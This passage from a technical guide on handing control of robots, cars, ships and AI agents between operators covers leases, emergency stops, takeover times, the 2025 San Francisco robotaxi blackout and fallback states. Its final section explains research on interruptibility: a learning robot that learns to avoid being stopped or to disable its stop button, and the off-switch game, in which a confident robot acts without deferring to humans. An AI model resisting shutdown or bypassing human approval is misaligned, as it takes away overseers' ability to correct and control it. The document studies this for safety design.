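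What operators see when control changes hands matters as much as who gets control. The programming interface in Boston Dynamics' *Lease* has separate errors for a lease that someone else already holds, one that a newer lease has displaced, and one that the robot has revoked because its holder stopped checking in. These errors go to the program, so its developer has to turn them into messages that operators can use, such as "Ben took control at 14:03".

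A control centre can keep operators from competing for control of a robot by making a request the normal method. Ben asks Ana for the robot, and she accepts or refuses. If she does not answer within a few seconds, or if a supervisor decides that she must hand it over, Ben can take control without her consent. Before he confirms, his screen should show what the robot is doing and name Ana, which would meet Boston Dynamics' condition that he know whom he is displacing. Either of them should be able to stop the robot at any point during the handover.

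### When the session ends before the job does

A session token can expire while the operator is steering. On Spot, a program can exchange a token for a new one without the password. If that fails, the operator has to type the password again. Too many wrong attempts lock the account for a short period, so an operator who keeps mistyping the password under stress could be locked out while the robot is moving.

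Boston Dynamics advises developers to send short commands repeatedly, so that the robot stops if the program fails. This would also limit the damage from an expired session, but a vehicle should not stop on a level crossing because a login has expired. It is better to renew the token in the background while the operator has control. An expired login should block new claims to control, but end the current one only once the machine is somewhere safe. This lets an intruder who has hijacked the session keep it for longer, so a supervisor needs a way to end it manually.

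#### The link drops

Spot's standard software checks in every two seconds by default to keep the lease. If a broken link stops these check-ins for too long, the lease becomes *stale* and another program can acquire it. The original owner keeps the lease if it reconnects before another program takes it.

Developers can add their own timetable for what the robot does when it loses contact with its operator. The example in Boston Dynamics' *Keepalive Service* records the event after 10 seconds, sends the robot back along its route after 15, switches off the motors after 25 and shuts down the whole robot after 60. A developer can tie this timetable to a particular lease, and the robot then deletes the timetable when it issues the next lease. If Ana's timetable was tied to her lease and Ben takes over, the robot will no longer walk home after losing contact unless his program sets up the timetable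 again.

#### The operator walks away

If an operator leaves the desk without signing out, the console keeps checking in and the robot can't detect that the operator has gone. Boston Dynamics lets developers make the check-ins depend on their own test, such as whether the screen has frozen. Developers could use the same feature to test whether anyone is present, with a seat sensor or a button that the operator presses every few minutes.

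Office computers lock the screen when nobody has used them for a while, which can be dangerous in a control room. CSF Tools' *AC-11* reproduces a control from the US standards agency NIST that locks a device after a period of inactivity, with an enhancement that hides the display's contents. An operator supervising an autonomous ship may touch nothing for an hour while watching it closely. A standard screen lock would hide the display and require a password before the operator could intervene. NIST allows organisations to adapt the control where emergencies require an immediate response, for instance by putting the display in a room that only authorised people can enter.

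### A stop without a login, steering with one

The conflict between security and speed is easy to calculate. A car at 50 km/h covers 13.9 metres per second. If a remote operator needs 20 seconds to enter a password and a code from a phone, the car travels

$$13.9 \times 20 \approx 278 \text{ metres}$$

before the operator can do anything. If the operator signed in at the start of the shift and needs only two seconds to claim the car, it travels 28 metres.

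Signing in early helps only the people on duty, but a bystander or a technician with a locked account may be the first to see a danger. Stopping should work without a login, while steering can require one, because a stranger who can steer a car could drive it into people, whereas stopping it causes a delay and perhaps a rear-end collision. On the Spot robot, anyone within reach can press a physical button at the back that cuts power to the motors, according to DroneDeploy's *E-Stop*.

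Stopping a machine "without a login" should mean pressing a button on the machine, or one in a guarded control room whose equipment the machine has already authenticated. Stop commands cannot be open to anybody on the internet, since an attacker could then halt a whole fleet. On ships and drones, the button should trigger a fallback state rather than cut the power.

#### What the security standards require

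Two widely used documents on industrial security support this division. IEC's *Industrial communication networks* (2013), better known as IEC 62443-3-3, sets security requirements for industrial control systems. According to its introduction, security measures should not be able to cause the loss of essential functions, including emergency procedures, but ordinary office security often can. Under its login requirements, identity checks should not delay emergency actions, and account lockouts after failed attempts should exempt operators who may need to respond immediately.

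The other document, NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), covers computers that control physical equipment. NIST wants strict access control that does not "hamper or interfere with human-machine interaction", and says security measures that impair safety are unacceptable. NIST's general catalogue of security controls also includes a way to override access restrictions in emergencies, such as a threat to life. The organisation decides in advance who may use the override and when, and the system records each use.

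The *supervisor override* requirement in IEC 62443-3-3 lets a supervisor set aside the normal limits on a user's permissions for a fixed time or sequence of events. It does not refer to overriding the AI. For example, if only senior staff may open a certain valve, a supervisor could let the operator at the desk open it for ten minutes. CIP, an open-source project for industrial software, summarises the matching requirement for individual components as a temporary increase in a user's privileges that the system records and controls.

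The standard requires supervisor override only at the upper two of its four security levels, so buyers should not assume their system has it. WinCC OA's *IEC 62443 FR*, the compliance table for a control-room software package, lists "Fail" for both supervisor override and *dual approval*, which requires a second person to agree to an action with serious consequences. Dual approval may suit a change to a chemical plant's safety limits, but a stop button should not require it.

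### An easy takeover that operators did not use

Operators may not take over even when it requires only one click. Researchers at Kyoto University tested a cartoon-like virtual agent that listens to people talk about their lives and gives short responses (Kawai, Lala and colleagues, 2024, *Evaluation of a semi-autonomous attentive listening system with takeover prompting*). A remote operator follows the conversation by video and clicks a microphone button to take over. The button lights up, and the user hears the operator's voice, altered to resemble the agent's. A second click returns the conversation to the software.

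In the pilot experiments, operators could step in whenever they thought the conversation was failing. Nearly half never did, even during long silences. The researchers suggest that the operators were unfamiliar with the system, felt it rude to interrupt, or could not judge when to act. Users rated the version with operators no better than the fully automatic one.

The researchers then had the software prompt the operator, giving a reason such as four seconds of silence or two very short answers in a row. In 20 sessions of eight minutes each, the operator took over a median of 4.5 times and spoke for about three seconds each time. Users rated this version significantly higher than the automatic one for empathy and for interest in the conversation. Differences in naturalness, satisfaction and timing were not significant, and a human operator who spoke throughout scored highest on everything.

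The result supports prompting operators, but it is weaker evidence about free human judgement, because the researchers forbade the operator to step in without a prompt. The same operator also handled every session and knew the purpose of the experiment. Forbidding unprompted intervention on a ship would be a serious mistake, because software that has misidentified a fishing boat as a buoy will not prompt anyone.

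### Taking over an AI agent's browser

Some AI agents use websites on a person's behalf, and the user can take over the browser. OpenAI's Operator, released in January 2025, worked in a remote browser that the user could control at any point. It prompted the user to take over to enter passwords and payment details, and OpenAI said the agent did not take screenshots while the user typed them. ChatGPT's agent mode, which replaced Operator later that year, also let users interrupt a task and take over the browser.

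The user is already logged in to the AI company's service, so taking control needs no further login and can be quick. Returning control needs more care, because if the user has signed in to a shop, the agent will then be working inside the user's shop account. This login gives the AI more authority, whereas in the designs above logging in gave authority to the human. Before releasing the browser, the user should check what the agent can buy or change from that account.

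After a takeover, the agent should also look at the page again before it continues. If the user removed an expensive item from the basket, an agent that follows its earlier plan may put it back, much as the valve controller in the previous section undid the operator's setting. The user should tell the agent about any change that must stay in force.

### A checklist for handing over between two people

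Ana and Ben lost track of ship B because the software moved its controls at 18:00 without either of them confirming the change. Pilots have a simple defence against this. In the exchange that American flying instructors teach, one pilot says "You have the flight controls", the other answers "I have the flight controls", and the first repeats the original words. A shore centre can build the same exchange into a longer procedure:

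1. **Choose the moment.** Avoid handing over in the middle of a manoeuvre unless waiting would be more dangerous.
2. **Sign in separately.** Ben uses his own account while Ana still has control, so that the log never records his actions under her name.
3. **Describe the situation aloud.** Ana gives the ship's position and speed, its next manoeuvre, any faults, and which functions the AI controller is running.
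4. **Pass on standing instructions.** She includes every limit she has given the AI controller, such as "stay 200 metres from the dredger".
5. **Repeat it back.** Ben summarises the situation in his own words and asks about anything missing. He may refuse the ship.
6. **Prepare the safeguards.** Ben checks his stop button and the settings for a lost link. On a robot like Spot, the operators should sit it down and switch off the motors before they change the stop configuration, because the change cuts the power.
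7. **Transfer command and control together.** Ana says "You have ship B", Ben answers "I have ship B", and Ana repeats her words. Ben then confirms on his screen, and the system moves the controls and the responsibility to him in one step.
8. **Test the controls.** Ben makes a small, harmless change, such as one degree of heading, and checks that the ship responds. Ana stays at her desk until it does.
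9. **Log the handover.** The system records the time and both names, and Ben adds the essentials: "18:06, ship B, Ana to Ben. AI steering, 8 knots, stay 200 metres from dredger. Test turn worked."

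## Allowing time for takeover and planning for no response

Ben can spend several minutes taking over ship B from Ana when nothing is wrong, but he may have only one minute if a ferry pulls out ahead. A designer therefore has to compare the length of a takeover with the time until harm occurs, and decide what the machine should do if the operator responds too late or not at all.

### The takeover time budget

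A takeover has six stages, and it succeeds only if they all fit into the time available:

$$T_{\text{detect}}+T_{\text{alert}}+T_{\text{understand}}+T_{\text{decide}}+T_{\text{act}}+T_{\text{machine}} < T_{\text{harm}}$$

Suppose a ship is heading at 12 knots, or 6.2 metres per second, for a fishing boat that its software has classified as a buoy. The first sign that the "buoy" is moving comes at 600 metres, which leaves 97 seconds. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

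| Stage | What happens | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | The software establishes that the "buoy" is moving | 8 |
| Alert | The warning crosses the satellite link and sounds at the operator's desk | 2 |
| Understand | The operator finds the boat on the camera and the radar | 30 |
| Decide | The operator chooses which way to turn | 10 |
| Act | The operator claims the steering and orders the turn | 5 |
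| Machine | The ship turns far enough to clear the boat | 60 |
| **Total** | | **115** |

The takeover is 18 seconds too slow. An earlier report of the software's uncertainty about the buoy would help more than a quicker way to claim the steering, because that stage takes only five seconds. A report at 800 metres would give the operator 130 seconds.

The time budget should use the times of a slow operator on a bad night, not an average one. It assumes that the software detects the problem. If it does not, the operator's 45 seconds begin only when they notice the boat themselves.

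### Ten seconds to respond on the motorway

Car regulators have put some of these times into law. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers *automated lane keeping systems*, which steer, brake and accelerate on roads that have a physical barrier between opposing traffic and no pedestrians or cyclists. The driver may do something else while the system drives but must stay available. The regulation has been in force since January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations treaty record. An amendment that took effect in January 2023 raised the top speed from 60 to 130 km/h.

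If the system reaches its limits, it issues a *transition demand*, a request that the driver take over:

1. The demand starts with a visual signal and a sound or vibration. The car also shuts off any films or games on its own screens.
2. After four seconds at the latest, the warning becomes stronger and has to include something the driver can feel.
3. If the driver has still not taken over, the car starts a *minimum risk manoeuvre*, which brings it to a standstill with its hazard lights on. It may not start this sooner than ten seconds after the demand, unless the car or the system has a severe failure.
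4. The car should aim to brake at no more than 4 m/s², which is firm but well short of an emergency stop.

At 130 km/h, or 36.1 metres per second, the car covers 361 metres in those ten seconds. Braking at 4 m/s² takes another

$$\frac{36.1^2}{2 \times 4} \approx 163 \text{ metres}$$

and nine seconds. The whole sequence therefore lasts 19 seconds and takes more than half a kilometre. For an event that the car knows about in advance, such as the end of the motorway, the demand has to come early enough for the car to stop before it gets there, even if the driver never responds.

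Ten seconds is too long to wait when the car must avoid an obstacle, and the UN does not intend the period for that. Suppose a car at 130 km/h detects a stationary lorry 200 metres ahead. If it brakes at once, it can stop with a deceleration of 3.3 m/s². If it first waits 2.7 seconds for the driver, it has about 100 metres left and needs 6.4 m/s², which the regulation would class as an emergency manoeuvre. The regulation therefore requires the system to keep driving during the transition demand, and to brake or swerve by itself if a collision is imminent.

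#### A driver who falls asleep

The car also has to check that somebody is there to respond. It must issue a transition demand if the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the seat belt. It must treat the driver as unavailable unless it has detected at least two signs of availability, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, within the last 30 seconds. If it deems the driver unavailable, it warns them, and it issues a transition demand if they don't respond within 15 seconds.

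If each step takes as long as these limits allow, a driver who falls asleep at 130 km/h could go unnoticed for 30 seconds. The warning then lasts 15 seconds, the transition demand 10 and the braking 9, for a total of 64 seconds, during which the car travels about 2.1 kilometres. That is tolerable only because the car can drive itself safely for the whole distance. A car that relied on its driver to spot hazards would need a much shorter sequence.

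#### When the driver overrides the system

Drivers can take over without waiting for a transition demand. Steering overrides the system once its force and duration exceed a threshold, which depends on whether the driver appears to be paying attention. Braking harder than the system also overrides it, but the system switches off only if the driver is holding the wheel as well. If a driver brakes with no hands on the wheel, the car issues a transition demand and keeps steering. This prevents an accidental touch from leaving nobody in control.

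The regulation's introduction says the driver can override the system "at any time", but its detailed rules allow two exceptions. The system may weaken or ignore an input that it predicts would cause an imminent collision, and during an emergency manoeuvre it may delay switching off until the danger has passed. Like the lockout in Auto GCAS, both exceptions are brief and apply only to imminent harm, but they depend on the car's sensors detecting the danger correctly. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) lists a British proposal from May 2026 to change "override" to "deactivate" in the introduction, but that wording would also overstate the driver's control, since the car may delay deactivation.

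#### The 2026 regulations

In June 2026, the UN's vehicle standards forum approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). There are two sets because countries follow different approval systems. One is UN Regulation 185. The document record at GlobalAutoRegs (2026) indicates that negotiators were still amending its fallback requirements shortly before adoption. The other, as described in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), requires manufacturers to document that the system can safely perform the entire driving task, and to monitor it after sale. Under this second standard, the fallback therefore cannot rely on a driver.

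### How quickly do drivers take over?

Ten seconds seems generous compared with the take-over times measured in experiments. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Take-over time ran from the request, or from the critical event if there was no request, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The studies reported 520 average times for different conditions, ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds.

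The differences between conditions are more useful to a designer than the overall mean:

| Condition | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Driver is holding a device, such as a phone | +1.33 s |
| Driver had their eyes closed* | +1.19 s |
| There is other traffic* | +0.49 s |
| Driver is doing a visual task with their hands free | +0.29 s |
| Driver could anticipate the request* | −0.54 s |
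| Driver is taking over for the second time, not the first | −1.00 s |
| Alert uses sound or vibration, not just a visual signal* | −1.41 s |

*Based on five or fewer studies.

Holding a phone delays takeover far more than watching a dashboard screen, probably because the driver has to put the phone down. Regulation 157 requires the car to shut off its own screens, but the car cannot make the driver put down a phone. Drivers in the experiments took over faster with practice, but a driver's first real takeover may come after months of uneventful driving, so the slower first attempts are a better guide to how much time to allow.

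The drivers with the longest average takeover time, 19.79 seconds, had a 60-second countdown, so they may have been able to respond sooner. In general, people took 1.35 seconds longer when they had more time available. A takeover time therefore reflects both how fast people can respond and how fast they think they need to.

In another analysis, of 51 studies, takeovers were about 15% faster with head-up displays, which project information into the driver's view of the road. Takeovers were also faster in heavier traffic, whereas Zhang and colleagues found they were slower. The effect of traffic probably depends on what the driver has to do, since a busy road makes the danger more obvious but leaves fewer places to steer.

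#### Why the average is a poor guide

Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, point out that the 129 studies supplied average times, so some individuals may have been much slower, and collisions happen to the outliers. As an invented example, suppose takeover times average 3 seconds with a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds and follow a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses. One driver in a hundred then takes more than 8 seconds, and almost three in a thousand take more than 10. If a million drivers received a transition demand, about 2,700 would not have taken over after 10 seconds, when the car is allowed to begin its stop.

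Martens and Zhang add that the analysis measured how soon drivers took over, but not how well they did it. A driver who jerks the wheel after 1.5 seconds gets a better time than one who looks in the mirror and changes lanes smoothly after four. The drivers may also have performed better than they would in everyday driving, because they knew they were in a study. Only five of the 129 studies used a real car.

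The results are even harder to apply to a ship. A driver is inside the car, feels it move and can look up to see the road. A remote operator has to work out which ship needs a takeover and what is around it, using whatever cameras the designer chose. The 20 seconds or more from the early experiments on inland vessels is a better starting point, though those vessels are simpler than an ocean-going ship.

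### Drivers who looked but did not act

The *out-of-the-loop problem* is that people who have not been controlling a machine are slower to notice that something is wrong and to understand what to do. Reliable automation makes this worse, because people have less reason to pay attention and get less practice at stepping in. Human factors researchers call this the "irony of automation".

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), a Volvo test-track study, examined whether making sure that people keep watching is an effective remedy. In three experiments, 106 drivers supervised highly reliable but imperfect automation. After 30 minutes, the car in front changed lanes and revealed either a stationary car or a garbage bag in the road. The drivers had to brake or steer because the automation would not avoid the object.

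Reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. But 21 (28%) of the 76 drivers who received reminders or explicit instructions about the system's limits still hit the object while looking at it. They apparently expected the car to deal with it.

Some drivers may have assumed that the researchers would keep them safe on a test track, and a garbage bag is not very frightening. Even so, the study is strong evidence against assuming that an attentive driver is ready to act. A camera that tracks the driver's eyes would have detected no problem with these 21 people. Regulation 157 uses similar signs, such as looking at the road ahead, to decide whether a driver is attentive. This is less of a problem under Regulation 157 than in a supervised car, since the system has to avoid collisions itself.

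The study's conclusion was that automation should either not rely on the driver or make it unmistakable that the driver has to act. A designer can do several things to achieve the second:

- Use sound or vibration as well as a visual signal, since operators may be looking elsewhere.
- State the problem, the deadline and what will happen otherwise: "Unidentified object, 600 metres. Ship will hold course. Steer within 40 seconds."
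- Put the relevant camera picture on the screen with the alert, so that the operator does not have to search for it.
- Show continuously what the AI controller has detected and what it plans to do. An operator who sees "buoy" next to a fishing boat can object before any alarm sounds.

Too many alerts can make operators less responsive. Fighter pilots switched off ground warnings that came too often, and a ship's operator who hears 30 harmless alarms a night will be slow to react to the next one. Another approach is to give operators real work, as DLR does when it assigns some flights to the human controller. This keeps them practised but leaves them less time to watch the machine.

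### One operator with many machines

An operator who can take over one ship in 45 seconds may be busy with another when the alarm sounds, so the time budget needs a seventh stage for waiting.

Suppose a fleet of robotaxis sends 80 requests an hour to three remote operators, who need an average of one minute for each. That is 80 minutes of work per hour, or enough for 1.33 people, so the operators are idle more than half the time. Requests still have to wait if several arrive together. Telephone engineers use the *Erlang C* formula to calculate how often this happens. With $c$ operators and enough work for $a$ of them, the probability of waiting is

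$$P_{\text{wait}} = \frac{B}{\sum_{k=0}^{c-1}\frac{a^k}{k!}+B}, \quad\text{where}\quad B=\frac{a^c}{c!}\cdot\frac{c}{c-a}$$

With $c = 3$ and $a = 1.33$, $P_{\text{wait}}$ is 18%. Because each request takes a minute on average to handle, the average wait in minutes is $P_{\text{wait}}/(c-a)$, or about 6.5 seconds over all requests. Requests that have to wait do so for 36 seconds on average. The formula assumes that requests arrive randomly and independently, and that handling times vary randomly around their average.

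| Requests per hour | Operators | Requests that wait | Average wait over all requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 3 | 18% | 6.5 s |
| 160 | 3 | 80% | 2 min 24 s |
| 240 | 3 | Eventually all | Grows without limit |
| 240 | 6 | 28% | 8.5 s |

Doubling the requests makes the average wait 22 times as long. If requests triple, the work requires four people but only three are available, so the queue grows by about one request per minute. After an hour, 60 cars are waiting, and the next one to call will wait about 20 minutes. A manager who looked only at the first row might have sent one person home because staff were idle.

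Sharing the queue shortens waits considerably. If each operator answered only for their own third of the fleet, 44% of requests would have to wait, and the average wait would rise from 6.5 to 48 seconds. Sharing is hard to reconcile with the principle of naming one responsible human per node. A company can share simple questions about traffic lights among operators because they need to know little about the car, but it cannot do this with ships because a master needs time to become familiar with each one. A shore centre should therefore expect longer waits than a robotaxi company with the same number of staff per machine, and it needs ships that can operate for longer without a response.

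The formula is also least reliable when it matters most, because a storm or a power cut makes many machines request help at once. If 200 cars each send one request within a few minutes, and each request takes a minute to answer, three operators need 67 minutes to answer them all. Answering them within ten minutes would take 20 operators, who would have almost nothing to do on a normal day. It is cheaper to let one operator send the same instruction to every affected car, or to make sure that a car can wait an hour without blocking anyone.

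### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and the traffic lights went dark. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sometimes requested a "confirmation check" from a remote human first. So many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed, and cars stood in the road waiting for answers.

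At first there were few problems. According to The Voice of San Francisco, a Waymo manager testified that requests overloaded the remote staff as the power cut continued into the evening. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm and resumed it the next day.

Waymo reported in a filing with the state regulator that, during the peak of the outage, its cars made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which they could not proceed without outside help. In more than 96% of these stops, the car then drove on by itself. In the rest, staff or others had to retrieve it. That is roughly one long stop for every four or five dark signals crossed, although the two counts may not cover the same hours.

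City officials gave a harsher account at a hearing in March 2026. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. At least three cars obstructed emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires. A Waymo representative describes such obstructions as a "small number of instances" in Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Both descriptions can be true, since even a few obstructions can cause serious delays.

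SFCTA also writes that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it probably misread Waymo's count of stops. Jacobs, in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*, puts the company's whole Bay Area fleet at more than 800 cars, so some must have stopped more than once.

The backlog also affected the people trying to clear the road. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one call took 53 minutes to reach a person, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. The surge that stopped the cars also slowed the hotline meant for reaching a human when a car was in the way. An emergency channel needs its own staff, just as an emergency stop needs its own wiring, so that it still works when the main system is overloaded or fails.

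#### Was it a failure of software or of staffing?

Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed, and called the event an "operational management failure". Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, made a similar point in Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), where she called for the federal government to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures.

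Waymo chose to change the software. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that the company can now alert the whole fleet to a regional power cut, so that cars at dark signals no longer need confirmation from staff. This removes most of the queue of requests, which extra staff could not have done at a reasonable cost. It also removes a human check from thousands of crossings. That may be a good trade if the cars were nearly always right to proceed, but Waymo has not published how often its staff told them not to.

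The fix is also specific to power cuts. After an earthquake, the cars might request help with cracked roads, fallen wires and people directing traffic by hand, and no single message would resolve all of those requests. Koopman argues in the Cyprus Mail article that regulators should demand proof that the companies can handle an earthquake. At the hearing, Waymo declined to disclose its ratio of remote operators to cars or when it would increase its capacity, so outsiders cannot estimate how large a surge in requests it could handle.

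California has since tightened its rules. *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* (Moon, 2026) reports penalties for obstructions of more than 30 minutes. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Kelety, 2026) reports that the state banned Waymo's cars from freeways in November 2026 after further incidents, calling them an "imminent hazard".

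### Choosing a fallback state

Waymo's confirmation checks were a form of approval, so a car that got no answer stayed stopped. That is cautious for a single car at a quiet junction, but during a blackout it left hundreds of cars blocking the streets. A designer has to choose what the system does when no one responds as carefully as any other action.

Stopping in a traffic lane is dangerous even for one car. Suppose the driver behind is doing 130 km/h, reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 7 m/s². They need

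$$36.1 \times 1.5 + \frac{36.1^2}{2 \times 7} \approx 147 \text{ metres}$$

If a bend hides the stopped car until the approaching driver is 100 metres away, the driver will hit it. At 60 km/h, the same driver needs only 45 metres to stop. This is probably why Regulation 157 allows speeds above 60 km/h only for cars that can change lanes during the minimum risk manoeuvre, for example to reach the hard shoulder. The regulation calls for the stopping place that reduces risk the most, and allows the car to stop in its own lane only when it can't reach a safer place.

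| Machine | Simplest fallback | What can go wrong | Usually better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse robot | Stop with the brakes on | It may block a fire exit | Stop, but keep exits clear |
| Car on a motorway | Stop in its lane | Another car hits it from behind | Stop on the hard shoulder |
| Robotaxi at a dark junction | Wait for an answer | It blocks an ambulance | Clear the junction, then park |
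| Multicopter | Hover | The battery runs out | Hover briefly, then fly home or land |
| Ship in a narrow channel | Stop the engine | Wind or current pushes it aground | Continue slowly to a waiting area |

The better fallback options need more of the machine to be working. A car cannot reach the hard shoulder if its side sensors have failed, and a drone cannot fly home without a position fix. The designer therefore needs a ranked list of fallbacks for each machine, ending with one that works when almost everything else is broken, which for a car may still be a stop in its own lane.

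The right fallback also changes during a journey. On the open sea, ship B could slow down and keep avoiding traffic for hours. Once it is in the port's narrow entrance, it may have nowhere safe to wait. The UN's rule for planned events offers a solution, which is to ask for the human while a good fallback is still available. If ship B approaches at 8 knots (4.1 metres per second), needs 600 metres to stop, and allows Ben three minutes to respond, it has to call him at least

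$$4.1 \times 180 + 600 \approx 1{,}340 \text{ metres}$$

before the last waiting area ends. If he does not answer, the ship stops there and never enters the channel.

A fallback that is safe for one machine may fail when many use it together. An analysis from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society notes that some of the stalled robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking other robotaxis, so some might have had to move before others could. A system that treats each car as independent cannot easily work out that order. Ships that all head for the same waiting area after a satellite failure would have a similar problem, so the shore centre should assign each ship a place beforehand.

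Finally, the designer must decide how the machine leaves the fallback state. Under Regulation 157, a car that has completed a minimum risk manoeuvre stays put until a person moves it, and the automated system remains unavailable until the next engine start. This suits a car whose driver has failed to respond, since the driver may be ill. It would have been a poor rule for the robotaxis, which had no driver on board. Most of them drove on by themselves. If every one had needed a person to restart it, the city would have had more than 1,500 manual retrievals instead of about 63.

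## Stopping AI agents that learn, plan and delegate

An ordinary warehouse robot responds to its hundredth stop as it did to its first. An agent that learns while it works may not, because each stop affects the reward it receives and so changes how it acts next time. An agent that plans can take the stop button into account when choosing its actions. An agent that delegates may have passed the work to other programs before an operator presses the button.

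### What a robot learns from being stopped

In *reinforcement learning*, software tries actions, receives numerical rewards and gradually shifts towards the actions that bring higher rewards. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that receives a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes inside a warehouse and 1 for carrying a box in from outside, which is the more important job. But it rains half the time, and then a person shuts the robot down and carries it indoors, so it receives no reward. The average reward for the outdoor job is therefore 0.5, ignoring the time it takes to go out, and the robot learns to stay inside.

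The robot has learned about the human's interventions as if they were part of the job. If it could also disable its stop button, the same learning process might lead it to do so. Orseau and Armstrong warn that trying to fix this by deleting the records of interrupted trips is likely to introduce a bias too. For example, if the operator steps in whenever the robot is about to drop a box, the remaining records will contain no drops.

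Orseau and Armstrong propose that an interruption temporarily replace the robot's choice of action, and that the robot use a learning rule that does not count the forced action against its own plan. An algorithm is *safely interruptible* if, after many interruptions, it still learns to act as though nobody would ever interrupt it again. This is a drawback when shutdowns are planned. A robot that people switch off at 2 am every night should put down the box it is carrying beforehand, and Orseau and Armstrong think this may need a completely different solution.

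### Why Q-learning passes and Sarsa fails

Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard learning algorithms. Both keep a table of estimates $Q(s,a)$, the long-run reward for taking action $a$ in situation $s$. After each step they adjust the estimate towards a target:

$$\text{Q-learning: } r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a') \qquad\qquad \text{Sarsa: } r+\gamma\,Q(s',a_{\text{next}})$$

Here $r$ is the reward just received, $s'$ is the new situation, and $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Q-learning uses the best action available in the new situation, whether or not the robot takes it. Sarsa uses the action the robot takes next, even if an operator forced it.

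Orseau and Armstrong show the consequence in a tiny world with two places and $\gamma = 0.5$. In the first place, the robot can collect 0.9 and stay, or collect 1 and move to the second place. There it can collect another 1, but an operator may force it into an action that pays nothing. Without interruptions, always collecting 1 is worth $1+0.5+0.25+\dots=2$, while staying put is worth $0.9\times2=1.8$. If the operator intervenes on at least half the visits to the second place, the better plan is worth at most

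$$1+0.5\times0.5+0.25\times2=1.75$$

Sarsa therefore learns to stay in the first location, where the operator never interrupts it. Q-learning still assigns the better plan a value of 2, so the robot keeps going where the operator can stop it. Sarsa needs a small change to do the same. When an operator interrupts, its update has to use an action drawn from the robot's own policy instead of the forced one.

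The proof requires the robot to keep trying every action in every situation, which it cannot do if people always stop it in the same place. Orseau and Armstrong therefore let the robot ignore the button some of the time, and less often as training continues. In one of their schedules, the robot obeys the button at step $t$ with probability $1-c/\ln t$, where $c$ is at most 1. With $c=1$, it would still ignore a pressed button about 7% of the time after a million steps. A smaller $c$ lowers that rate, but a real emergency stop button should work every time, even if the robot then learns less about the places where people stop it.

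Orseau and Armstrong also leave open whether *policy-search* methods, which adjust behaviour directly instead of through a table of values, can easily be made safely interruptible. Reinforcement learning for language models mostly uses such methods, so the guarantee may not cover today's AI agents.

### The off-switch game

An agent that has finished learning can still plan ways to avoid being switched off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) work out when a rational agent would have a reason not to disable its off switch. In their model, a robot tries to do what a human values but is unsure what that is. It can act immediately, bypassing the human, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. If it waits, the human can allow the action or switch the robot off.

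Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. (These numbers are invented.) Then

$$\text{acting} = 0.6\times10+0.4\times(-20)=-2$$

$$\text{deferring to a perfect judge} = 0.6\times10+0.4\times0=6$$

Deferring to a perfectly rational human is better because the human blocks the action only when it is harmful, so the robot in effect learns from the human's decision whether the action is good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to such a human is never worse than the alternatives, however confident the robot is.

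Now suppose the human makes the wrong choice 20% of the time. Deferring is then worth

$$0.6\times0.8\times10+0.4\times0.2\times(-20)=3.2$$

This still beats acting or switching off. The ranking changes as the robot becomes more confident:

| Robot's confidence that the action is worth +10 | Acting | Deferring to a perfect judge | Deferring to a human who errs 20% of the time | Best choice with the fallible human |
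|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | −11 | 3 | −0.4 | Switch itself off |
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 3.2 | Defer |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 7.4 | **Act without asking** |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 8 | **Act without asking** |

The robot stops deferring at about 89% confidence. At 95%, the human would have to err less than about 9.5% of the time for deferring to be the better choice. Acting without deferring is dangerous if the robot's confidence is misplaced. A robot that calculates 95% when the true figure is 60% will act without asking, with an expected loss of 2, when asking would have had an expected gain of 3.2.

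A flat error rate is more pessimistic about human judgment than the paper's own model, in which people err less when more is at stake. In that model, a person who wrongly blocks the +10 action 20% of the time would allow the −20 action only about 6% of the time. Deferring is then worth 4.3 when the AI is 60% confident that its action is the good one, but at 95% confidence acting is still worth more than deferring.

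Making the robot less confident gives it more reason to defer, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that adding artificial doubt makes it less useful. Designers should aim for accurate confidence, which is hard to achieve in the unfamiliar situations where operators are most needed.

### What the game leaves out

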